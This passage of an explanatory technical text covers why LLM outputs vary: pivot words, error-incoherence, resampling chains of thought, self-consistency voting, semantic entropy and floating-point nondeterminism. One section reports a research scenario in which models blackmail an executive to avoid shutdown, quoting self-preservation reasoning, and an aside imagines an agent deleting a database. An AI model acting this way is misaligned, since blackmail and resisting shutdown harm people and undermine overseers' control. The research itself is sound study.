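A single earlier word can also affect what comes next. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed one earlier word at a time and recomputed the next-token probabilities. They called a word a pivot if removing it moved the token the model had written into or out of first place. In one example, the model had given "complete" a probability of 14.4 per cent. Removing an earlier "and" lowered this to 8.5 per cent, and "significant" then ranked first at 12.1 per cent.

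The researchers then marked each pivot in the text and asked the same model whether deleting it would change the next word. Two Qwen3.5 models wrongly predicted no change for 31 to 80 per cent of pivots, depending on the model and test. For two Gemma 3 models, the range was 11 to 46 per cent.

This is good evidence against relying on a model's own account of which words influenced it, but weaker evidence that irrelevant words control the reasoning. The test counts only changes in which token ranks first, so, like greedy decoding, it magnifies small shifts in probability. Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence of a kind that would rarely appear in normal use.

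Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect on final answers. From the words in each prompt that the model judged irrelevant, they picked the most influential, blocked most of its direct effect on later tokens and generated the response again. On GSM8K, 23 per cent of the final answers changed, more of them from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 72.3 to 81.2 per cent. For this experiment, the researchers told the model that common function words are almost always filler, so its judgements about relevance partly reflected their instructions.

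### Different texts with the same answer

The other 77 per cent of final answers stayed the same, although the model wrote new responses. *Thought Anchors* also shows that a conclusion can be settled long before the text ends. Bogdan and colleagues analysed each solution only up to the point where more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer. After that, sampling could still change the wording but almost never changed the result.

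The purpose of the test therefore determines whether to compare the wording or the conclusions. If two agents fix the same bug, differences in their wording probably don't matter, but it matters a great deal if one of them deleted a database while fixing it.

### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

A longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to take a different path, but also more chances to correct itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined how the length of reasoning relates to the kind of errors a model makes. They divided error into two parts:

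$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the spread around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost all inconsistent.

Their coding measure applies this to an agent whose code passes a test with probability *p*, where the target is to pass every time. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − *p*. For several tests, the measure adds up the variances and the errors separately before dividing. The table shows three invented agents.

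| Agent | Passes test 1 (%) | Passes test 2 (%) | Average (%) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.9 |

Agents A and B fail equally often, but only A's failures are predictable. Agent C fails least often yet has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends on the make-up of the errors, not on how many there are.

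Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, sampling each at least 30 times per question. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. Across these tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions also tend to require more reasoning, which could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the GPQA responses to each question at the median amount of reasoning, and did the same with the number of actions on SWE-bench. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, while average accuracy was about the same in both.

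A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A run that happens to be long therefore differs from one that is long because the user asked for more reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the model keeps reasoning when it has not settled on an answer, in which case the length would be a symptom of the inconsistency.

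The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* gives another explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one could make a plausible case for more. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. The split by median length can't rule this out.

The variance measured on GPQA and MMLU includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as chance, because each set of 30 samples used ten different selections of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs for each. The results for the safety questions and SWE-bench don't have this problem, because the researchers repeated the same prompt.

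The broader conclusions drew more criticism. Hägele and colleagues suggested that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. A model that hardly ever made a mistake would count as highly incoherent if its variance, though tiny, were slightly larger than its bias. RobertM also argued that the results on model size were mixed and could not support predictions about superintelligent systems, but accepted the finding about length.

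Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result about long tasks their most robust finding. The objection to the definition seems right to me as a warning about the word, because agent C would be the safest of the three to use.

 

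### Reading one chain of thought as evidence

When a model does something harmful, its written reasoning often seems to explain why. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested such an explanation in a fictional scenario where an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the system down that afternoon. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models, then resampled each sentence 100 times.

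Some of the chains contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which read like a motive. Removing a sentence once is a poor test of its effect, because the model may express the same idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

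Macar and colleagues do not claim that this settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, since a motive could affect the computation without appearing in the text. The comparison also uses only continuations in which the idea never returned, and these may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, a single transcript containing the sentence about survival would not have been good evidence that the sentence was the cause.

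A tester who edits a model's reasoning only by hand could wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no influence on the decision. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely.

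The cause of an answer can also be missing from the chain of thought. In another experiment, the prompt for a multiple-choice question included a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The researchers selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small decisions, so a reader looking for one false sentence would probably not find it.

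Comparing many chains can reveal this kind of influence. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name, which suggested, for example, a Black woman or a White man. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of eight résumés. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision, although the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

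A single chain of thought proves that the model can produce that reasoning, which may be enough to justify an investigation. Supporting a claim about what caused the decision requires resampling, and detecting small effects takes many samples. With 100 continuations for each of the two versions being compared and a rate near 50 per cent, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance.

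People who run open-weight models can do these experiments themselves. The token-level method is unavailable on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI does not accept requests for token probabilities. Sentence-level resampling doesn't need them, but it requires restarting the model from a chosen point in its reasoning. Without that access, testers can only run the whole prompt many times and look for sentences that tend to accompany a decision, and these correlations can mislead. In the résumé experiment, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

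## Sampling many reasoning paths and combining the answers

Since a model's reasoning can lead to different answers on different runs, a user can run the model several times and combine the results. The best-known method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The user prompts the model for a chain of thought, samples several complete responses, discards the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer.

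Wang and colleagues give the example of a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The model has to work out how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled path subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both gave the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues expected correct reasoning paths to lead to the same answer more often than incorrect ones.

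Voting estimates which answer has the highest total probability over all the paths that lead to it, while greedy decoding follows a single path. Suppose a model has only three paths, which diverge at the first token. One has probability 0.4 and leads to answer X, and the other two each have probability 0.3 and lead to answer Y. Greedy decoding returns X, although 60 per cent of sampled responses end in Y. Beam search would also return X, because it looks for the single most probable text.

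With 40 paths per question, self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's score on the GSM8K word problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Five or ten paths gave most of the benefit. Weighting each vote by the probability of its response, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1 per cent), because the model assigned its responses similar probabilities. Varying the prompt helped much less than sampling. When the researchers shuffled the worked examples 40 times and used greedy decoding, LaMDA-137B's score rose from 17.1 to only 19.2 per cent, compared with 27.7 for self-consistency.

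### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right with probability *p*. The chance that most of five samples are right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^j (1-p)^{5-j}$$

For *p* = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to about 68 per cent. For *p* = 0.4, the sum is about 32 per cent. The table gives the percentage chance of a right answer for larger votes.

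| One sample | 5 votes | 15 votes | 41 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 21 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 68 | 79 | 90 |

Voting therefore makes wrong answers more stable too. When each sample has a 40 per cent chance of being correct, two single samples agree 52 per cent of the time, while two separate votes of 41 samples each agree about 82 per cent of the time, usually on the wrong answer.

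These figures apply to a single question, so a benchmark average isn't enough to predict the effect of voting. A model that always solves 60 per cent of the questions and never solves the rest also scores 60 per cent, but voting would not change its score.

If a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, so the benefit of voting depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a 30 per cent chance of being right can be enough if the wrong answers are scattered. In the earlier example, where each answer had a 40 per cent chance of being right, two right answers out of five would win if no two wrong answers were ever the same. The chance of success would then rise to 71 per cent, with ties broken at random.

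### When the most common answer is wrong

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA science test. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6 per cent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses.

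The share of harmed questions overstates the harm because it counts every question with any loss, such as one where the chance of a right answer fell from 2 per cent to zero. The models were also weak and the questions hard, and we would expect voting to reduce accuracy wherever the most common answer is wrong.

An obvious remedy is to vote only on the questions where voting helps, but this requires identifying them. Bahuguna drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64 samples. For Qwen, this used about 40 samples per question and scored 36.8 per cent, so it saved computation without improving accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated what small models could achieve with a perfect rule for deciding when to vote. The rule matched the accuracy of always taking five votes or beat it by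 up to 74 per cent in relative terms, using 23 to 30 per cent of the computation. But a perfect rule needs to know the right answers, so these figures are an upper limit on what a real rule could achieve.

Reasoning has two opposite effects on voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight samples per question from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off. For each question with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random were the same:

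$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong samples and *n_a* is the number of those that gave the wrong answer *a*. If three of four wrong samples give 12 and one gives 15, *C* is 6/12, or 0.5.

With reasoning on, this measure rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it went from 0.38 to 0.51. It also rose when only questions on which both modes made at least two mistakes were counted, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. This restriction helps control for the fact that more accurate models make mistakes on a different, probably harder, set of questions, which could otherwise explain the increase.

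Concentrated errors make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the share of questions where fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

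Strong models leave little for voting to correct. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a vote of five corrected GPT-5's answers to 18 of 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test and spoiled none. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports a gain of 0.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require facts from several documents. On 250 questions, that is a single extra right answer for about 20 times the tokens. (A second model chose the most consistent answer, so this was not quite a plain vote.)

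Loo calls the practice wasteful, which is reasonable for everyday use. However, sampling 15 paths raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500 from 98 to 99.6 per cent. This removed four fifths of the errors, which could be worth the money if each error is expensive.

### Search strategies

Self-consistency combines only finished answers, while search strategies also evaluate partial solutions and select which to continue. In tree of thoughts, a program prompts the model for several possible next steps, an evaluator (often the same model) scores the resulting partial solutions, and the program extends the most promising ones.

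The Game of 24 is a typical test. A player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. With 3, 5, 6 and 8, the player can start with 6 − 5 = 1, which leaves 1, 3 and 8, and multiplying these gives 24. Starting with 3 × 5 = 15 leaves 6, 8 and 15, which cannot make 24, so a good evaluator would reject that branch immediately.

A breadth-first search keeps several partial solutions at each step, much as beam search keeps several partial texts. A depth-first search follows one partial solution until it fails, then backs up. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions such as looking up a document, and Fleet of Agents runs several searches in parallel and shifts computation towards the promising ones.

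All these methods draw many samples within a single run, but two runs can produce different results. If an evaluator rates one early step incorrectly, the program can discard the only branch that leads to a solution.

### How much the strategies vary between runs

The most extensive measurements come from *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026). *ReasonBENCH* tested ten strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and separately tested 12 models with direct prompting. The six tasks were the Game of 24, college science problems, programming, HotpotQA, sonnet writing and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The researchers aimed for 30 runs of each combination of model, strategy and task, with each run covering a whole test set of 50 to 109 items.

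Fleet of Agents had the highest average score across the tasks, at 0.45 out of 1, followed by breadth-first tree of thoughts at 0.41. Depth-first tree of thoughts averaged 0.09, lower than direct prompting, partly because its outputs did not fit the format of some tasks.

ReAct was the best strategy on HotpotQA, outscoring the second-best, Fleet of Agents, in 77 per cent of comparisons between runs. The paper's abstract includes this figure but not the fact that it comes from one task. Someone who ran each strategy once would have had about a 23 per cent chance of not seeing ReAct ahead. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging five runs of each would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent.

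To compare variation across tasks of different difficulty, the researchers converted the score *x* of run *i* on task *b* into a z-score:

$$z_{i,b} = \frac{x_{i,b} - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

The mean *μ_b* and standard deviation *σ_b* come from all runs of all systems on that task. Run Noise is the variance of one system's z-scores within each task, averaged over the tasks. Global Noise is the variance of all its z-scores pooled across tasks. For example, a system with z-scores of 1.0 and 1.2 on one task and −1.0 and −0.8 on another has a Run Noise of 0.02, because its runs on each task are nearly the same, but a Global Noise of 1.35, because it is good at one task and bad at the other.

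Self-consistency had the highest Run Noise of the ten strategies, at 8.1, compared with 2.7 for a single chain of thought and 1.2 for Fleet of Agents. This is odd because self-consistency averages out random variation, and Wang and colleagues had found standard deviations of at most half a percentage point between runs.

The Run Noise figures also don't fit the metric's definition. The z-scores on each task must have a variance of 1 across all strategies, so the average Run Noise can hardly be above 1, yet all ten published values are. The appendix gives a maximum of 0.052 for strategies, so the main table probably uses a different scale or contains an error. The confidence intervals don't show unusual instability either. The interval for self-consistency's average score was 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for a single chain of thought.

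In those scores, self-consistency did worse than the single chains it was supposed to improve on. After the researchers clarified the prompts and improved the programs that read the answers, self-consistency scored 0.41 and a single chain scored 0.40. The original version had apparently lost many answers because of formatting problems, so *ReasonBENCH* is weak evidence that voting itself makes results less stable.

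The researchers also looked for causes of the variation by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Average score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0, 0.35 or 0.7 | Little change | No consistent change |
| Clearer prompts and better answer reading | Higher | About the same |
| Perfect evaluator in the Game of 24 | Higher | Smaller |
| More reasoning effort | No reliable change | No reliable change |
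| Larger model from the same family | Higher | Smaller |

The evaluator result is the most useful for anyone building a search strategy, because it identifies a part they can improve. But a perfect evaluator is possible only where a program can check whether a partial solution can still lead to a correct answer, as in the Game of 24.

Potatmitis and colleagues found a similar spread in results at temperature zero and at 0.7, which shows that setting the temperature to zero doesn't make these systems repeatable. They conclude that token sampling does not explain the variation, but the experiment can't show how much sampling contributes at 0.7. They tested three strategies, not including self-consistency, on a model hosted by OpenAI, where temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs. Some strategies also make random choices of their own. One early difference can send a search down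 another branch, so a small disturbance at temperature zero might produce about as much spread as ordinary sampling.

Potatmitis and colleagues then split the variance in item scores by source. Differences between tasks, systems and items, and their combinations, explained about three quarters of it. Repeat effects, where one whole run scored higher or lower than another, explained 1.2 per cent for strategies and 0.6 per cent for models. About a quarter remained unexplained.

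Chance can account for much more of the variance than the 1 per cent explained by differences between whole runs. A system with a 50 per cent probability of solving each of 100 questions would usually score within 10 points of 50, and differences between whole runs would explain about 1 per cent of the variance in individual results. The other 99 per cent would also be chance, because it would come from questions that are right in one run and wrong in the next. The quarter of the variance that *ReasonBENCH* leaves unexplained probably consists largely of such changes, since the analysis has no other category for them.

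### Disagreement as a warning sign

Repeated samples are useful even without a vote, because disagreement among them suggests that the model is unsure. Wang and colleagues found that answers were more often right when more samples agreed on them. A program can measure agreement between short answers by counting matches, but this can miss agreement between full sentences, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

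Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and put two answers in the same group if a language model judged that each implied the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would share a group. Semantic entropy uses the same formula as next-token entropy, with groups of answers in place of tokens. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. In a simpler version, it is the group's share of the samples. This version performed about as well, and it also works with models that do not reveal token probabilities.

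*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that wrote "D" in response to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, with a token entropy of practically zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Grouping the samples by answer gives shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, which shows uncertainty that the token entropy did not.

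Researchers often test such a measure with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues obtained 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy that treated every wording as different. Grouping can also introduce errors. For example, when asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged them as likely errors.

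Later methods try to get more information from the samples or to use fewer of them. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logits instead of probabilities. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and Ma and colleagues report that using this level improves detection. The method requires access to logits, which most hosted models don't provide. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracks uncertainty about the final answer after each step of one chain. Chains in which uncertainty fell at every step were more often right, but the total size of the fall predicted almost nothing about whether the answer was right.

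### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they state that it does not address consistent mistakes. A model that learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, in which case the entropy will be zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions.

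In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all had the same wrong meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The second figure is low almost by definition, since the samples don't disagree when the error is self-consistent. It is more worrying that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If that trend continues, disagreement between samples will reveal a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

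*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) offers similar evidence. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed with each other more than those of the other models tested, but this agreement had the weakest correlation with whether the majority answer was right, at 0.20.

A different model may not make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model and trained a small classifier on that model's internal activity. Combined with a similar classifier for the original model, it detected more of these errors in all their tests.

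Voting across models is less promising when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. Part of the difference from Tan and colleagues' results may come from the format, since multiple choice offers only a few wrong answers. The vote also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones.

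*Odds Law* (2026) shows how quickly shared errors limit the value of extra voters. If the correlation between voters is *γ*, the result of *n* votes is only about as stable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise finds that combining models improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ, so a tester choosing a second model should check which questions it gets wrong as well as how many.

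## Why outputs still vary at temperature zero

On most servers, the same prompt doesn't produce the same text every time, even when the program always takes the most probable token and so uses no random numbers. The differences start in the sums that produce the logits, because a computer rounds after every addition.

### A sum that depends on its order

Suppose a computer stores only three significant digits of each number. If it adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 after each addition and ends with 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010. The exact total is 1012.

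Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers and round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format accurate to between two and three decimal digits. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 to the first small number and then adds the second, each result rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format accurate to about seven digits, both orders give the same total for these three numbers, though many other sums still differ in the last digit.

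The number of possible results grows quickly with the number of terms in a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) includes a test with eight numbers that should sum to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. A language model adds thousands of products to compute a single logit, after many layers of similar sums.

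### From server load to a different text

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) would otherwise be mostly idle. Each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, runs as a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among the GPU's cores. The fastest way to divide it depends on the batch size.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *CoRun* with a sum of four numbers and two cores. If the request is alone, each core adds one pair, and the kernel then combines the two results. If there are four requests, both cores can stay busy without splitting any sum, so each core adds all four numbers of a request from left to right. With the numbers above, the sum would be 1010 when the request is alone and 1000 in a batch of four. Requests join and leave between tokens, so the batch size can change many times while the server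 is writing one answer.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result regardless of how many other requests share its batch. Most fast kernels are not, so the logits for the same prompt can change slightly when the server is busier. The top token usually stays the same, and the text changes only when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

In one run recorded by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91. In another, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. A rounding error could cause even this large a change, because the first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of only 0.125 between the logits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next value would have been enough to produce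 a tie.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common near-ties are. In 2.6 million tokens that three small open-weight models generated with greedy decoding, the top logit typically exceeded the second by 4 or more, which makes the top token over 50 times as likely as the next. But the gap was less than 0.1 for about 1 per cent of tokens, and less than 0.001 for about 1 in 10,000. The share of tokens with a gap below a given size was roughly proportional to that size. Making the arithmetic ten times more precise should therefore cut token changes about tenfold, but no amount of extra precision is guaranteed to prevent them all.

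After one token changes, the rest of the text usually differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then sent them again at six per second so the server processed them in groups. In most of the answers they show, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, the two versions usually differed at the next token as well.

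### The dispute over the cause

The usual explanation used to be that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it is done, the order of the additions changes from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation and attribute the order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Writing in 2025 about the Thinking Machines article, the programmer Simon Willison said that he had believed it too, "like many others".

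Thinking Machines Lab tested whether the order in which parallel GPU cores finish changes the result. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last bit. The finishing order can affect a kernel's result only if the kernel uses atomic adds, which add each core's result to the total as it arrives. According to the article, a language model's forward pass (the computation from input to logits) normally contains no atomic adds. Programmers can avoid them with little loss of speed by giving each core a fixed share of the work and combining the results in a fixed order.

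The number of rows in the multiplication did affect the result. Multiplying one row by a matrix gave a different result from multiplying the same row as part of a batch of 2,048, although each calculation gave the same result every time it was repeated. A server that received the same requests at the same moments would therefore return the same answers. But users can't control what other people send, so the variation looks random to them. CPUs and Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

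The main experiment used Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". At temperature zero, 1,000 requests for 1,000 tokens each produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts had the same first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

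This shows that batch-invariant kernels were enough to make the output repeatable. That result alone does not rule out the older explanation, because a kernel with a fixed order of additions also removes any effect of thread timing. The repeated matrix multiplication is better evidence against that explanation, at least for this operation. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of automatically written kernels, also reports that atomic adds can make runs differ but are uncommon, though not absent, when current models generate text. *Batch Invariance*, part of the documentation for the model-serving program vLLM, describes replacing atomic adds in the kernel for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model.

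*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that even when the server handled one request at a time, outputs differed depending on whether it had reused stored work. Servers store intermediate results for the opening of a prompt, such as a long set of instructions, so they can skip that part when the next request has the same opening. The model then processes fewer tokens in one pass, which can change the order of additions just as a different batch size does. The Thinking Machines article had already pointed out that a kernel must give the same result however the server divides up a request.

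Hydari and Iqbal call the older explanation incomplete, which seems fair. Everyone in the dispute agrees that rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations, but not on what changes that order. On ordinary servers, the evidence favours changes in batching and caching over thread timing.

### Nine points from rounding

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores, using greedy decoding with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which DeepSeek had trained to reason. They tested each model on five mathematics and programming benchmarks under 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They varied these settings deliberately, so their measurements don't depend on who is right about thread timing.

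The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 settings on AIME'24, the 30 problems of the 2024 contest. FP16 is another 16-bit format, slightly more precise than BF16.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
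| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

In the six settings with A100 GPUs, the first model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in BF16. In FP32 it solved 13 every time. A model that had an independent 50 per cent chance on each problem would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 9.1 \text{ points}$$

so greedy decoding in BF16 varied about as much across these settings as if the model had tossed a coin for every problem. Twelve settings give only a rough estimate, and the A100 settings alone had a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

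Long reasoning makes two runs more likely to differ because every token is another chance of a near-tie. If *p* is the chance of a change at one token, Cooper and colleagues estimate that two runs of *L* tokens differ somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. In their measurements, moving to a different type of GPU in BF16 typically shifted the gap between the top two logits by 0.063. Suppose the share of tokens with a gap below *x* is 0.1*x*, which is within the range they found. Only half of the shifts raise the second token relative to the first, so *p* is about 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.3 per cent. Two answers of 200 tokens would then differ 47 per cent of the time, and two of 2,000 tokens would almost always differ. In FP32, the typical shift between two of the GPU types was only 0.000018, so two answers of 2,000 tokens would differ about 0.2 per cent of the time.

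But length doesn't fully explain the results in the table. On AIME'24, Qwen2.5-7B's texts also diverged on every problem in BF16, but its accuracy hardly changed. It solves only about 11 per cent of these problems, and a different text doesn't affect accuracy if both answers are wrong. The DeepSeek-trained Qwen model solves around half, and many more of its answers could therefore switch between right and wrong.

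Each changed answer moves the score more on a short test. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The same model's standard deviation was 9.15 points on AIME'24, or fewer than three problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, or about five of its 500 problems. If all the problems were equally uncertain, the deviation would shrink with the square root of their number, to about 2.2 points on MATH500. The actual figure was probably lower because the model solves about 87 per cent of MATH500, which leaves fewer borderline problems.

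Averaging over repeated samples also reduces the variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per AIME problem at temperature 0.7 and averaged the scores, the standard deviation of the average score across six settings was below 0.9 points for all four models, even in BF16. They recommend repeated sampling when there is enough compute, and FP32 when reporting a single greedy run.

### Expert routing

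Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains a number of smaller networks and uses only a few of them for any one token. *Variational Routing* (2026) describes the standard procedure. A part of the layer called the router gives every expert a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer uses the *K* experts with the highest weights. Its output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} p_i \, E_i(u)$$

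where *u* is the vector that represents the token, *E_i* is an expert and *p_i* is its weight.

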